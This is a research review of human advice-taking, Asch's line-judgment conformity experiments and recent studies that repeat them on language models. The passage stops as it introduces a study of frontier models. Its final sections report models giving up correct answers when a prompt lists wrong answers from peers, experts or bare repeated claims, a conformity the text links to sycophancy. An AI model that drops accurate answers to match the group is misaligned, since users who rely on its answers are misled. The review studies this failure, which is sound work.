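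Two groups that give advice the same average weight can have very different accuracy. Suppose ten judges have an adviser who is exactly as accurate as they are and whose errors are independent of theirs. Four ignore the advice, five average it with their own estimate and one adopts it, so their average weight is 0.35. In another group of ten, everyone moves 35 percent of the way toward the advice. Error variance falls by 25 percent in the first group and about 45 percent in the second, because judges who keep their own estimate or adopt the adviser's gain no accuracy on average.

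The first group could do better if its members could tell when the adviser was closer to the truth. People can do this to some extent. In another of Yaniv's experiments, half of the advice pointed toward the correct date and half away from it, and students gave more weight to the helpful half. When the advice was moderately distant, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to helpful advice and 0.23 to unhelpful advice.

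The same problem affects comparisons with language models. A model that always moves a third of the way toward a user's estimate gives advice the same average weight as one that adopts a third of users' estimates outright and ignores the rest, but only the second would ever repeat a user's badly wrong figure as its own.

### Distant advice and several advisers

Yaniv also tested whether the weight depends on how far the advice is from the student's own estimate. The computer chose advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the student's first answer. The more accurate half of the students gave these weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The weights for the less accurate half did not decline in this way (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). Both responses are sensible. The more accurate students' own errors averaged 35 years, so advice nearly a century from their answer was probably badly wrong, while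 the less accurate students were mostly guessing and had less reason to think so.

Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, found the opposite pattern when 35 students estimated the calories in various dishes. Advice about 240 calories from the student's estimate had a weight of 0.17, while advice about 30 calories away had a weight of only 0.05. Someone who hears a nearly identical estimate may become more confident without changing their own. In other studies that Hütter and Ache cite, weight was highest at middle distances, which were about as far away as the "distant" advice in their study. Their result also reversed when extreme values were included. The evidence that people discount very distant advice is therefore firmer than the evidence about how they treat close advice.

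In their next experiment, Hütter and Ache let participants look at as many other estimates as they wanted before answering. Participants looked at an average of 8.8 when the advice was far from their own estimate and 7.3 when it was close. People outside the laboratory can also ask someone else when they hear a surprising opinion, but the standard design doesn't allow this.

When judges have several advisers, they also favour opinions close to their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave students two, four or eight estimates at once. The students kept their first answer about 40 percent of the time regardless of how many estimates they saw, although those answers were exactly right less than 5 percent of the time. With four or eight advisers, the rule that best matched the students' final answers was to drop the one or two opinions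 furthest from their own and average the rest.

The extra opinions cut the students' average error by 27 percent with two advisers, 28 percent with four and 33 percent with eight. The students would have done better by taking the median of all the opinions, including their own. They were right to ignore outliers, but they identified them by their distance from their own opinions when they should have used the distance from the middle of the group.

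An average of several opinions also deserves more weight than a single opinion. If a judge hears the average of four people who are independent and as able as the judge, each of the five opinions should count for a fifth, so the advice should get a weight of 0.8. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe a 2009 study in which Mannes found that people gave more weight to groups than to individuals, but did not increase that weight enough as the groups grew. In the five experiments of *They don’t Know Better than I do*, a substantial proportion of participants chose to base a perceptual decision on the display instead of the group's responses, and lost accuracy as a result. They were more confident than the other participants but no more accurate.

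### Advice on television

Most of this evidence comes from students answering trivia questions for small sums. Løhre and Halkjelsvik instead studied a Norwegian game show, *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), where contestants could win up to about $10,000. Each contestant estimated odd quantities, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and tried to beat the viewers' average answer. Contestants could ask for advice once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio, and once from viewers in their home town, whose answers were averaged.

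The 49 contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58. They adopted it completely in 22 percent of cases and ignored it in 12 percent, whereas participants in laboratory experiments ignore advice far more often than they adopt it completely.

It is unclear why contestants discounted advice so little. The strangeness of the questions is a plausible reason, since other experiments have found that people take more advice on difficult tasks. Other explanations fit less well. Contestants decided when to ask and might have saved their requests for questions that baffled them, but they gave advice about as much weight in the last rounds, when most of them had to use up any requests they had left, as in earlier ones. In the final round, the weight was unrelated to the amount of money at stake. Politeness toward people in the studio is also an unlikely reason, because contestants gave the home-town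 average at least as much weight as they gave their friends and family.

The contestants' estimates were no more accurate after the advice, and always averaging their own estimate with the adviser's would hardly have helped. The contestant and the adviser had erred in the same direction about 80 percent of the time, so averaging could cancel little of the error. Giving the advice a weight above 0.5 therefore neither hurt nor helped accuracy much.

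Discounting can also disappear in expert work. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an experiment by Pálfi and colleagues (2022) in which general practitioners read descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of cancer. The doctors gave a validated risk algorithm's estimate an average weight of 0.54. The patients were fictional, so high stakes can't explain this result.

### Why people discount advice

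Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimates but not those behind the adviser's. This fits the finding that more knowledgeable students discounted advice more, perhaps because they could recall more in support of their answers. In his first experiment, the more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested this explanation by misleading people about which answer was theirs. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw each of their answers beside another person's. On one or two questions, the experimenters secretly presented the participant's real answer as the other person's and put a different number in its place. Depending on the experiment, 68 to 84 percent of participants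 later said they had noticed nothing. If people were weighing the reasons behind their first answer, they should have favoured the supposed advice, because it was actually that answer.

Participants instead favored the number labeled as their own. In the second experiment, the substitute number was the participant's own answer about another country, so both numbers were equally familiar. Participants gave their real answer, which they thought was advice, a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.20 for actual advice on the questions that the experimenters had not altered. The label was enough to make people stick to a number, and a related effect appears when a language model is shown its own first answer.

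The original reasons therefore can't be the main cause of discounting, at least for quick estimates like these. People might still invent new reasons for whatever number they believe is theirs. Trouche and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling another group of participants to answer as quickly as possible, and found just as much discounting. But those participants still took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds without the instruction, so they had plenty of time to think of a reason.

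Anchoring is another proposed cause. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* explains that judges may stay too close to their first estimate and so think too little about the advice. Trouche and colleagues object that anchoring usually fades quickly, while judges still discount advice after doing several other tasks. Their swap experiment is stronger evidence against anchoring, because participants gave less weight to the number they had actually entered for a country than to one they had entered for a different country. Trouche and colleagues also cite Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's finding that people who saw others' opinions before forming their own used them with little bias. Judges seem to discount advice only when they have an answer they regard as their own.

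Overconfidence explains only part of the effect. Soll and Mannes (2011), whose results Trouche and colleagues summarise, asked judges to rate their own ability and the adviser's. The judges overrated themselves, but they gave the advice even less weight than those ratings justified. Trouche and colleagues add that the more accurate participants in their own experiments discounted advice no more than others did. This is weaker evidence because it depends on accurate people knowing that they are accurate. Yaniv's more accurate students also did discount advice more.

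Trouche and colleagues suggest that people discount advice out of caution. Other people's interests rarely match our own exactly, so it may make sense to be wary of what they say when it conflicts with what we already believe. On this view, a good argument or evidence of expertise can overcome the wariness, but people who are given only a stranger's number have neither.

Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, tested this idea by varying the players' incentives. Two players answered the same questions in turn. After making a first attempt, the second player saw either advice from the first player or the first player's actual answer. When the payoffs made the players rivals, the advice was least honest and the second player was least influenced. Second players who had a choice preferred to see the actual answer. These results do not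 establish that distrust causes people to discount advice in ordinary experiments, where the adviser has nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

The experiments on labelled advisers in Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* come closer to measuring the effect of suspicion alone. Participants estimated dates with help from two computer-generated advisers that worked identically, but they read that one would always give its best advice and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. They rated the honesty of each piece of advice before using it. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted adviser and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. A second experiment, which described whole groups of advisers in this way, found weights of 0.55 and 0.44. The two comparisons included only 15 and 43 people, respectively.

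A weight of 0.67 still reflects some discounting, because the best weight in that experiment would have been roughly 0.85. The advice was off by about 8 years on average and the participants' first answers by about 19, and the two sets of errors were independent because the computer scattered its advice at random around the correct year. Suspicion makes discounting worse, but people apparently still discount advice somewhat without it, at least when they don't know how good the adviser is.

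### When discounting makes sense

*Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* (Jaquiery, 2021) uses computer simulations to support the case for discounting advice in ordinary life. Each simulation followed 1,000 artificial agents over 100 generations. Each agent made 60 decisions, each time combining its own estimate with another agent's. More accurate agents had more offspring, which inherited the weight their parent gave its own estimate.

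The best weight on one's own estimate was 0.5 when advisers were honest and equally able. Jaquiery then had agents occasionally give wildly wrong advice deliberately. Even when fewer than one answer in a hundred was misleading, agents evolved to put a weight of 0.7 to 0.8 on their own estimates, which is about the weight people use in many experiments. Advice that was merely noisier than the agents' own estimates, by about 30 percent, had a similar effect. Agents also evolved to discount advice somewhat when all of them were honest and equally able, as long as they differed in how strongly they expressed the same degree of confidence.

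These results show that discounting can be a good policy for an agent that must treat all advice alike. The simulated agents could not notice that a claim was absurd or learn which advisers to avoid. People can do both, and someone who rejected the rare absurd claim could safely give the rest more weight. Jaquiery acknowledges that subtler deception would have to be more common to have the same effect. Two experiments on the third scenario found no sign that people trust advisers more once they are familiar with how those advisers express confidence. Jaquiery suspects the design was at fault.

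People in laboratory experiments lose accuracy by giving advice too little weight. *Social information use and social information waste*, a review of research on five experimental tasks, counted 45 studies in which people made too little use of information from others and four in which they made too much. It concludes that no single explanation fully accounts for the pattern.

Giving advice too little weight reduces accuracy more when the adviser knows more than the judge, even though people discount such advisers less. If the judge's and adviser's errors are independent, giving an equally accurate adviser a weight of 0.37 leaves the error variance only 7 percent above the minimum. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, a weight of 0.48 leaves the error variance 64 percent above the minimum.

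### Treating unequal partners as equals

In some settings people give other people's opinions too much weight. Mahmoodi and colleagues studied pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China who made perceptual decisions together, and estimated how much weight each person gave to their partner's opinion. Partners gave each other nearly equal weight regardless of how much they differed in ability, so the better partner listened too much and the worse one too little. Mahmoodi and colleagues called this the equality bias. It persisted even when the experimenters told partners about the gap in ability or paid them to make the pair as accurate as possible.

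*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may treat their partners as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a difficult decision. Avoiding conflict is a form of normative influence, and it matters more when two people must agree on one answer than when a judge gives an estimate in private. Social motives may still affect people who decide alone. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a 1997 study by Harvey and Fischer in which experienced participants moved somewhat toward the advice of novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help.

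In both the equality bias and egocentric discounting, people adjust too little to differences in ability, although the two seem to contradict each other. Soll and Mannes had judges estimate how many points basketball teams scored per game, with advisers who were better than the judge, equally good or worse. According to Jaquiery, judges took the most advice from better advisers and the least from worse ones, but they relied more on themselves than on the adviser even when the adviser was better.

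The human baseline is therefore more than an average weight of 0.39. It also includes this limited adjustment to how able the adviser is.

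## Experiments on people who face a unanimous group

People in most judge-advisor experiments answer in private. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied a more uncomfortable situation, in which one person openly disagrees with everyone else in the room about something they can all see. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the main experiment.

About eight male students sat in a classroom, and all but one were confederates working with the experimenter. On each of 18 trials, the students looked at one card showing a single line and another showing three, and took turns calling out which of the three matched the first in length. On 12 "critical" trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he answered. On the first critical trial, the confederates matched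 a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches, and on later trials their errors were as large as 1¾ inches. They spoke firmly but did not argue with the participant, look at him or act surprised at his answers.

The task was easy. When 37 other students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, they made three mistakes in 444 judgments.

### How often people went along

The 123 participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8 percent of critical trials, nearly always the one the confederates had given. On the other trials, almost two thirds of the total, they gave the correct answer even though it meant disagreeing with the whole group. Individuals differed greatly in how often they conformed.

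| Critical trials (of 12) on which the student erred | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 24% |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 28% |
| 4 to 6 | 20 | 16% |
| 7 to 11 | 33 | 27% |
| All 12 | 6 | 5% |

Only 39 of the 123 students went along with the group on more than half of the critical trials, yet people often cite the experiment as proof that most people conform most of the time. Textbooks have encouraged this misreading. The British Psychological Society (BPS) describes a survey by Griggs of 20 recent textbooks, in which 16 mentioned that about 75 percent of the students went along at least once, but none mentioned that 95 percent defied the group at least once.

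Students tended to decide early whether to go along with the group. Of the 94 who ever did, more than half had done so by the second critical trial, and only seven did so for the first time in the second half of the session. Few students therefore went along at close to the average rate of 36.8 percent, much as few people move close to 39 percent of the way toward advice.

Some students compromised between the correct answer and the group's. When the confederates chose the worst of the three lines, 19 percent of the students' errors were choices of the other wrong line, which was closer to the correct length. In all but one of these errors, the chosen line's length fell between that of the correct line and that of the confederates' choice. The students' error rate also rose with the length of the line, from 28 percent at 3 inches to 48 percent at 8 inches.

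### Group size and a single ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes later versions of the experiment in which the number of confederates varied from one to 15. Students who faced a single opponent erred 3.6 percent of the time. The error rate rose to 13.6 percent with two opponents and 31.8 percent with three. Larger groups had little further effect, with error rates of 35.1 percent for four opponents, 37.1 percent for seven and 31.2 percent for 15.

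When students had one ally in the room who gave correct answers, they erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and students began to err about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

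An ally who gives the right answer offers both support and evidence about which answer is correct. To separate the two, Asch had the dissenter give wrong answers that differed from the majority's. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose a better but still incorrect one, the majority's effect fell by about a third. When the dissenter chose the worst line, students answered incorrectly only 9 percent of the time.

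The last result is difficult to explain if students were only weighing evidence about the lines. A dissenter who picks the worst line gives a student no direct reason to prefer his own answer to the majority's. The dissenter may have made it less embarrassing to stand out, which would have reduced normative influence, the pressure to go along in order to be accepted. But he may also have shown that people in the room could badly misjudge a line, which would be a reason to trust the majority less.

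### Other countries and later decades

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments that used the line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants followed the group on 29 percent of critical trials, but individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 percent. Close copies of the 1956 experiment averaged 25 percent. The average effect size was 0.92, so facing a group raised the number of errors by almost one standard deviation, a measure of how much participants in the same experiment differed from one another.

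Conformity in the 97 American experiments declined steadily after the early 1950s. Women conformed somewhat more than men, so the figure from the original all-male experiments may be a little low for people in general. Conformity was higher in countries where surveys showed that people valued the group more and individual goals less. These values predicted conformity better than the size of the majority did. Ten of the 17 countries contributed only one experiment each, so the evidence on individual countries is thin.

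Bond and Smith also found more conformity with larger majorities. A straight line fitted the American results about as well as curves that level off, so their analysis does not confirm that conformity stops rising once the majority reaches three or four people.

The effect still appeared when Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 202 students, each facing five confederates. Students who received only a fixed fee gave the wrong answer on 33 percent of critical trials, and those who earned an extra Swiss franc for every correct answer did so on 25 percent. The 33 percent is close to the original result, but it doesn't show that conformity has stopped declining, because some of the Bern comparisons were deliberately difficult. Among students without the bonus, error rates on individual critical trials ranged from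 10 to 47 percent.

The same students then answered five political questions after hearing the confederates' answers. Seventy-two percent of students said that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29 percent when the confederates said they should not. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. No students answered the questions without hearing the group, so it is unclear how far either answer moved them from what they would otherwise have said.

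### Private answers and outsiders

When a student repeats a group's wrong answer aloud, an observer can't tell whether he believes it. Having students answer privately helps because the group can't disapprove of an answer it never learns. Any conformity that remains is more likely to be informational influence, in which people treat the others' answers as evidence. The drop in conformity between public and private answers is a rough measure of normative influence, in which people go along with the group to avoid disapproval.

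By this measure, normative influence is surprisingly weak. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, anonymity cut errors by only about a sixth. Bond and Smith found no significant difference overall between public and private answers, although only 14 of the 133 experiments they analyzed hid answers from the group. They did find significantly less conformity in private answers among experiments that used the 1956 lines or a close variant, after removing four outliers.

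The experimenter still sees answers that are hidden from the group. Several of the original participants worried about spoiling his results, and some watched him for signs of a reaction, so even a private answer can be an attempt to please him.

Several studies cited by Bond and Smith, including Abrams and colleagues (1990), found that people conform more when the majority belongs to their own group than when it consists of outsiders. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists the same result from a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Outsiders presumably see lines just as well, so their answers should be equally good evidence. The difference suggests that people care more about agreeing with their own group, though they may also trust its members more. In their own analysis, Bond and Smith found that outsiders had significantly less influence in the American experiments,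 but the difference was no longer significant when they included other countries and accounted for cultural values.

### What the students said

Asch interviewed each student immediately after the session. He asked most of the questions before revealing the deception, so many answers were guarded, and he thought the students generally played down the group's effect on them. When 58 students estimated how often they had gone along with the group against their own first choice, they guessed too low by four trials on average.

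Doubt was common even among students who resisted the group. Of the 54 students who answered a question about it, 70 percent said the others had made them doubt their own accuracy. Among students with no more than two errors, 45 percent admitted feeling tempted to answer as the group did, compared with 85 percent of those with more errors.

Those who went along with the group had different reasons. Some decided that the group must be right. One student, who erred eight times, said he was "visually sure" of his own answer but "judged that I certainly was wrong", because he knew the seven others were normal. Others still thought the group was mistaken but could not bear to stand out, and Asch thought this was probably the most compelling reason for yielding. A very few insisted that they had reported what they saw on every trial. Asch doubted that their eyesight had changed and thought it more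 likely that they had become confused and adopted the group's judgment without realising it.

The students who resisted were just as varied. Some were confident. Others thought the group was probably right but called out their own answer because they believed their job was to report what they saw. One of them made only one error, although he said that, given the others' opinions, he would call himself wrong.

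The error rate is therefore a poor measure of belief. It includes students who never believed the group's answer and leaves out students who believed it but did not say so.

### Was it unreasonable to go along?

Several students defended their doubts by pointing out that they were outnumbered. One said there was "a greater probability of eight being right". This reasoning can be sound. Suppose people misjudge lines like these one time in a hundred. A student who has looked at the cards should start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of his own answer. If an equally accurate person independently gives a different answer, the odds become even. If a second such person agrees with the first, they become 99 to 1 against the student's answer. On these assumptions, anyone facing two or more opponents should have changed his mind.

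But the argument depends on the others having judged independently. Three people who each err one time in a hundred will all misjudge the same line about once in a million trials. If the student seems to see this happen, he should suspect that their answers have a common cause, as they might if the others were copying the first speaker or playing a trick. If he thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of something like that, and a 1 in 100 chance that he has misjudged the line himself, the odds are about 5 to 1 that he is right. If he puts the chance of a shared mistake at 1 in 1,000, they are about 10 to 1 against him.

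Adding more people barely changes this second calculation, because a fifteenth person can copy the first as easily as a third can. That could explain why the original error rates levelled off. Many students correctly suspected copying. The first confederate had the answers on a small card, and the others followed his lead.

So a student could reasonably have believed either answer, depending on how likely he thought a shared mistake was. The small effect of a single opponent is harder to explain, though it resembles egocentric discounting. If both people are equally accurate, one contrary answer should leave the student undecided, but students gave in to a lone opponent only 3.6 percent of the time.

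The main objection to the argument from numbers is that it can defend only students who believed the answer they gave. The lines were easy to tell apart, and Asch reports that errors often went against what the students clearly saw. Some students followed the others despite suspecting them of copying. A student who decided that the other seven were probably right was deferring, perhaps reasonably, while one who gave an answer he thought was wrong in order to fit in was doing something closer to sycophancy. Many students gave mixed or contradictory reasons, so we cannot tell how much of the 36.8 percent was deference and how much was closer to sycophancy.

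Saying something one doesn't believe can be sensible when little depends on the answer. One student who went along with the group ten times said the question hadn't seemed important enough to stand out over. Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, note that most Western cultures treat going along with the majority as a sign of weakness. Bond and Smith note that people elsewhere may see public agreement as tactful and open disagreement as insensitive. The students' agreement may be socially excusable, but the experimenter had asked them to be as accurate as possible.

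Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason not to agree with the group just to be polite. The bonus in Bern reduced errors by only 8 percentage points, which suggests either that many students really were unsure or that one franc was too little to outweigh the discomfort of standing out.

Franzen and Mader also describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people identified figures they had seen while two confederates gave wrong answers. The chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. It is reasonable for people who want to be right to rely more on themselves when they can see the answer clearly and more on others when they cannot, but the experiment was small and later studies of payment have produced conflicting results.

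## The group experiment repeated with language models

Researchers repeat Asch's experiment with language models by replacing the seven other people in the room with a prompt that lists the answers other participants supposedly gave. They then ask the model for its own answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put 3,299 reasoning questions to 11 models, once alone and once after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. Five large models changed an average of 23.5 percent of the answers they had got right alone, ranging from 10.0 percent for Llama-3.1-405B to 39.7 percent for Gemma2-27B. A much smaller model, Qwen2-7B, changed 95.3 percent.

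In another version, the agents answered earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. The five large models gave up 47.2 percent of their correct answers, apparently to avoid agreeing with a group that had been unreliable. That can be sound reasoning, because agreement from people who are usually wrong is evidence against an answer.

### Seven wrong answers in a prompt

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, followed Asch's design more closely. They tested 12 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. These included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of the line task in which each line was a row of equals signs.

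Each model first answered every question alone. If its answer was right, Soffer and colleagues asked it the question again in a new conversation that did not include its first answer. The new prompt listed the choices of seven participants, who had all picked the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these repeated questions on which the model switched to the group's option.

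The models conformed 13.3 percent of the time on average. Soffer and colleagues compare this with the 32 percent in Asch's first report, from 1951. Asch's larger experiment, published in 1956, gave 36.8 percent. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 40.8 percent of the time, but none of the other eleven exceeded 16.9 percent. When the prompt asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, the average fell to 6.7 percent.

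Asch's students had to state any disagreement aloud to people sitting beside them. A list of answer letters in a prompt is more like Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous setting, in which students followed the group on about a quarter of the trials where it was wrong. The models did so about half as often.

The tasks also differed in a way that should have made the models conform more. Asch's students could easily see which line was right, but models with 4 billion parameters or fewer got only 48 percent of the three-option line questions right when answering alone. If such a model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew about 22 percent of them, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. It is reasonable for a model to drop a guess when seven others disagree.

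Conformity was highest on the tasks the models found hardest. For each model, Soffer and colleagues ranked the tasks by how badly the other eleven models did on them, and this ranking predicted where the model would conform (the average rank correlation was 0.48). The six models that got at least 70 percent of the questions right when answering alone had a conformity rate of 10.4 percent. People also conform more when the lines they are comparing are harder to tell apart.

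Guo and colleagues found that the effect of uncertainty with a single user varied by subject. Across their seven models, the average switch rate on economics questions was 10.1 percent for consistent answers and 37.6 percent for varying ones. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 29.0 and 39.6 percent. The models also adopted more plausible suggestions more often.

### Allies and group labels

In Asch's 1951 report, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from 32 percent to 5.5 percent. When Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven participants give the right answer, the models' average conformity barely changed, from 13.3 to 14.1 percent. Five models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more with an ally than without one, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose by 9.6 percentage points. The four largest models conformed less, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 points. The smaller models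 mostly kept giving the group's wrong answer until the allies approached a majority of the seven.

A small response to one ally is not necessarily a flaw. If the participants judge independently and equally well, an ally reduces the net votes against the model's answer from seven to five. Five votes are still strong evidence, so a listener who only counted votes would hardly respond to the ally. An ally may also help people partly by making it less embarrassing to stand out, and a model may not feel that embarrassment. However, vote counting cannot explain why some models conformed more with an ally.

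Soffer and colleagues also assigned the model and the participants to groups. Conformity fell from 13.3 to 4.2 percent when the model belonged to "Group Blue" and the participants to "Group Green", and rose to 16.4 percent when everyone belonged to Group Blue. An ideal observer would ignore the colours, which are unrelated to who is likely to be right. Abrams and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who conformed 58 percent of the time with their own group and 8 percent with outsiders, although sharing a group raised the models' conformity much less.

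The models followed seven "AI assistants" 17.4 percent of the time and seven "human participants" 11.8 percent of the time. Soffer and colleagues argue that this counts against treating conformity as a form of sycophancy. They reason that a model that had learned to please people should follow a human group most closely, since agreeing with another AI does nothing to please people.

When participants had group labels, a correct ally could increase conformity to the wrong answer. Averaged over three kinds of labels, models conformed to their own group 16.7 percent of the time when the group was unanimous and 21.4 percent when an outsider gave the right answer. Models also followed participants described as safety-aligned or safety-audited 19.6 percent of the time and those described as lacking these credentials 6.2 percent, although the credentials are weak evidence of whether someone can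 answer a science question. Asking models for reasoning removed most of the effects of group membership, but Soffer and colleagues did not repeat the credentials test with reasoning.

### The same answer without a speaker

A line such as "Person 1: The answer is B" contains both a speaker and a claim, and either could change a model's answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two effects by deleting the speaker. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After a model answered a question, they inserted six lines asserting the wrong answer it had rated most probable, then asked the question again.

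| Text inserted before the model answers again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six claims for an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six claims by numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six claims with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six claims by named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| Six claims by a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
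| Six claims from a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

Repeating a claim without attributing it to anyone flipped about two thirds of the models' correct answers. Attributing the claim to numbered people reduced the effect, and giving those people names and a conversational tone returned it to its original level but no higher. Attributing the claim to an expert panel added 12.9 points, and so did attributing it to a document.

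This control separates the effect of the speakers from the effect of the claim itself. The speakers' effect is the model's conformity rate when they make the claim minus its rate when the same claim appears without them, which is −9 points for numbered people, about zero for named people and +13 for the expert panel. The 47-point rise from 10.3 percent for a plain request to 57.4 percent for numbered people therefore can't be attributed to the group, since the same words without the group produce an even larger rise. Asch had no matching control, such as a card with the wrong answer printed on it, so the human rate can't be divided in this way. Comparing the total rates for people and models therefore doesn't show how strongly each responds to social pressure.

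Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat the repeated answer as evidence, which would make the effect mainly informational. In a smaller test with two of the models, a bare claim flipped 97.0 percent of correct answers, but the same text flipped only 52.0 percent when the prompt called it an unrelated random string. The models evidently took some account of the text's source, but a reasonable listener would give a random string no weight at all.

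Other results also suggest that the models do not weigh evidence carefully. In the same two models, one bare claim flipped 91.6 percent of correct answers, while six identical claims flipped 74.7 percent. When the six unattributed lines repeated the right answer, the full set of models still switched away from it 25.7 percent of the time. These switches cannot be deference, because the models moved away from the claimed answer. The inserted text seems to disrupt small models' answers regardless of its content.

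A model might also treat unattributed text in a chat as coming from the user who sent it, so removing the attribution would not remove the speaker. This can't be the whole explanation, because the claims flipped 67.7 percent of correct answers when the prompt presented them as part of a corrupted log.

The control doesn't rule out normative influence either, because nothing in Hu and Qu's prompts made the speakers' opinion of the models matter. In Bito and colleagues' vote between fruits, four of six models conformed more when told they would keep working with the same people. Five conformed more when the others had seen the room and its lighting, so some models responded to both social stakes and relevant knowledge.

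### Why one test finds 13 percent and another 66

The 66.5 percent is for claims without speakers, so the 13.3 percent in Soffer and colleagues should be compared with the 57.4 percent for numbered people. The gap is still 44 points.

Model size explains little of the gap between the two studies, since both tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. With numbered people, these three gave up 60.9, 77.8 and 48.5 percent of their correct answers in Hu and Qu's study, compared with at most 16.9 percent in Soffer and colleagues'. The choice of wrong answer matters somewhat more. When Hu and Qu picked it at random instead of using the model's own second choice, the rate for numbered people fell from 57.4 to 48.7 percent. Hu and Qu also counted a switch to any wrong answer, whereas Soffer and colleagues counted only a switch to the group's answer. This difference can't explain much of the gap,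 because when Hu and Qu's models flipped, most of the probability went to the answer asserted in the prompt.

The most likely main cause is that Hu and Qu left the model's first answer in the conversation and then asked again. Asking again suggests that something was wrong with the first answer, and the new text supplies a replacement. In the other design, the model receives the question and the group's answers together, so it has no earlier answer to reconsider. The wording may also have contributed, because Soffer and colleagues' instructions included "Be precise and confident in your judgments."

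Two more studies partly support a link between keeping a model's first answer in view and a high rate of flipped answers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) also kept the first answer in view, and six unanimous wrong peers flipped 79.6 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers. Weng and colleagues did not show the model its first answer, and six wrong agents flipped 35.3 percent for the same model. But Qu and colleagues found a rate of only 18.4 percent for Gemma-2-9B, and Weng and colleagues found that nearly all of Qwen2-7B's correct answers were flipped. Keeping the first answer in view is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a high rate, and none of the four studies varied that feature alone.

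The design without an earlier answer is closer to Asch's, because his students heard the group before they answered. Its 13.3 percent is therefore the better figure to compare with the human 32 percent, while Hu and Qu's procedure is closer to pushback. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less when they had committed to an answer first, but most of the models in these studies switched more often in the designs that kept their first answer in view.

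### When the group is right

Qu and colleagues tested models with groups that were right as well as groups that were wrong. A model could do well on a test with only wrong claims by ignoring everyone. They compared unanimous groups with a mixed group in which three of six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful revision from 15.6 to 62.9 percent, while unanimous correct peers raised the rate of beneficial revision from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

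The comparison makes the wrong group look too powerful and the correct group too weak, because the mixed group already favoured the right answer by three votes to one, which protected correct answers and corrected some wrong ones. As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, the questions a model first got wrong were also probably harder. Hu and Qu's later experiment on the same questions found almost no asymmetry. Wrong claims by numbered people flipped 57.4 percent of correct answers, and correct claims fixed 55.5 percent of wrong answers.

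Facing a unanimous group, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 percent of its correct answers and corrected 98.2 percent of its wrong ones, so it almost always adopted the group's answer. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 percent of its correct answers and corrected 5.0 percent of its wrong ones. The harmful revision rate alone would make Gemma look far better, even though it rarely corrected itself when the group was right.

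Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved conformity to wrong groups, but they did not test a group that was unanimous and correct, so reasoning may also reduce conformity when the group is right. Qu and colleagues found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor a prompt to reflect reliably reduced harmful revisions while preserving beneficial ones.

### Frontier models and answers close to their own

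The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model the same question 100 times and compared its distribution of answers before and after it saw the group's choice.

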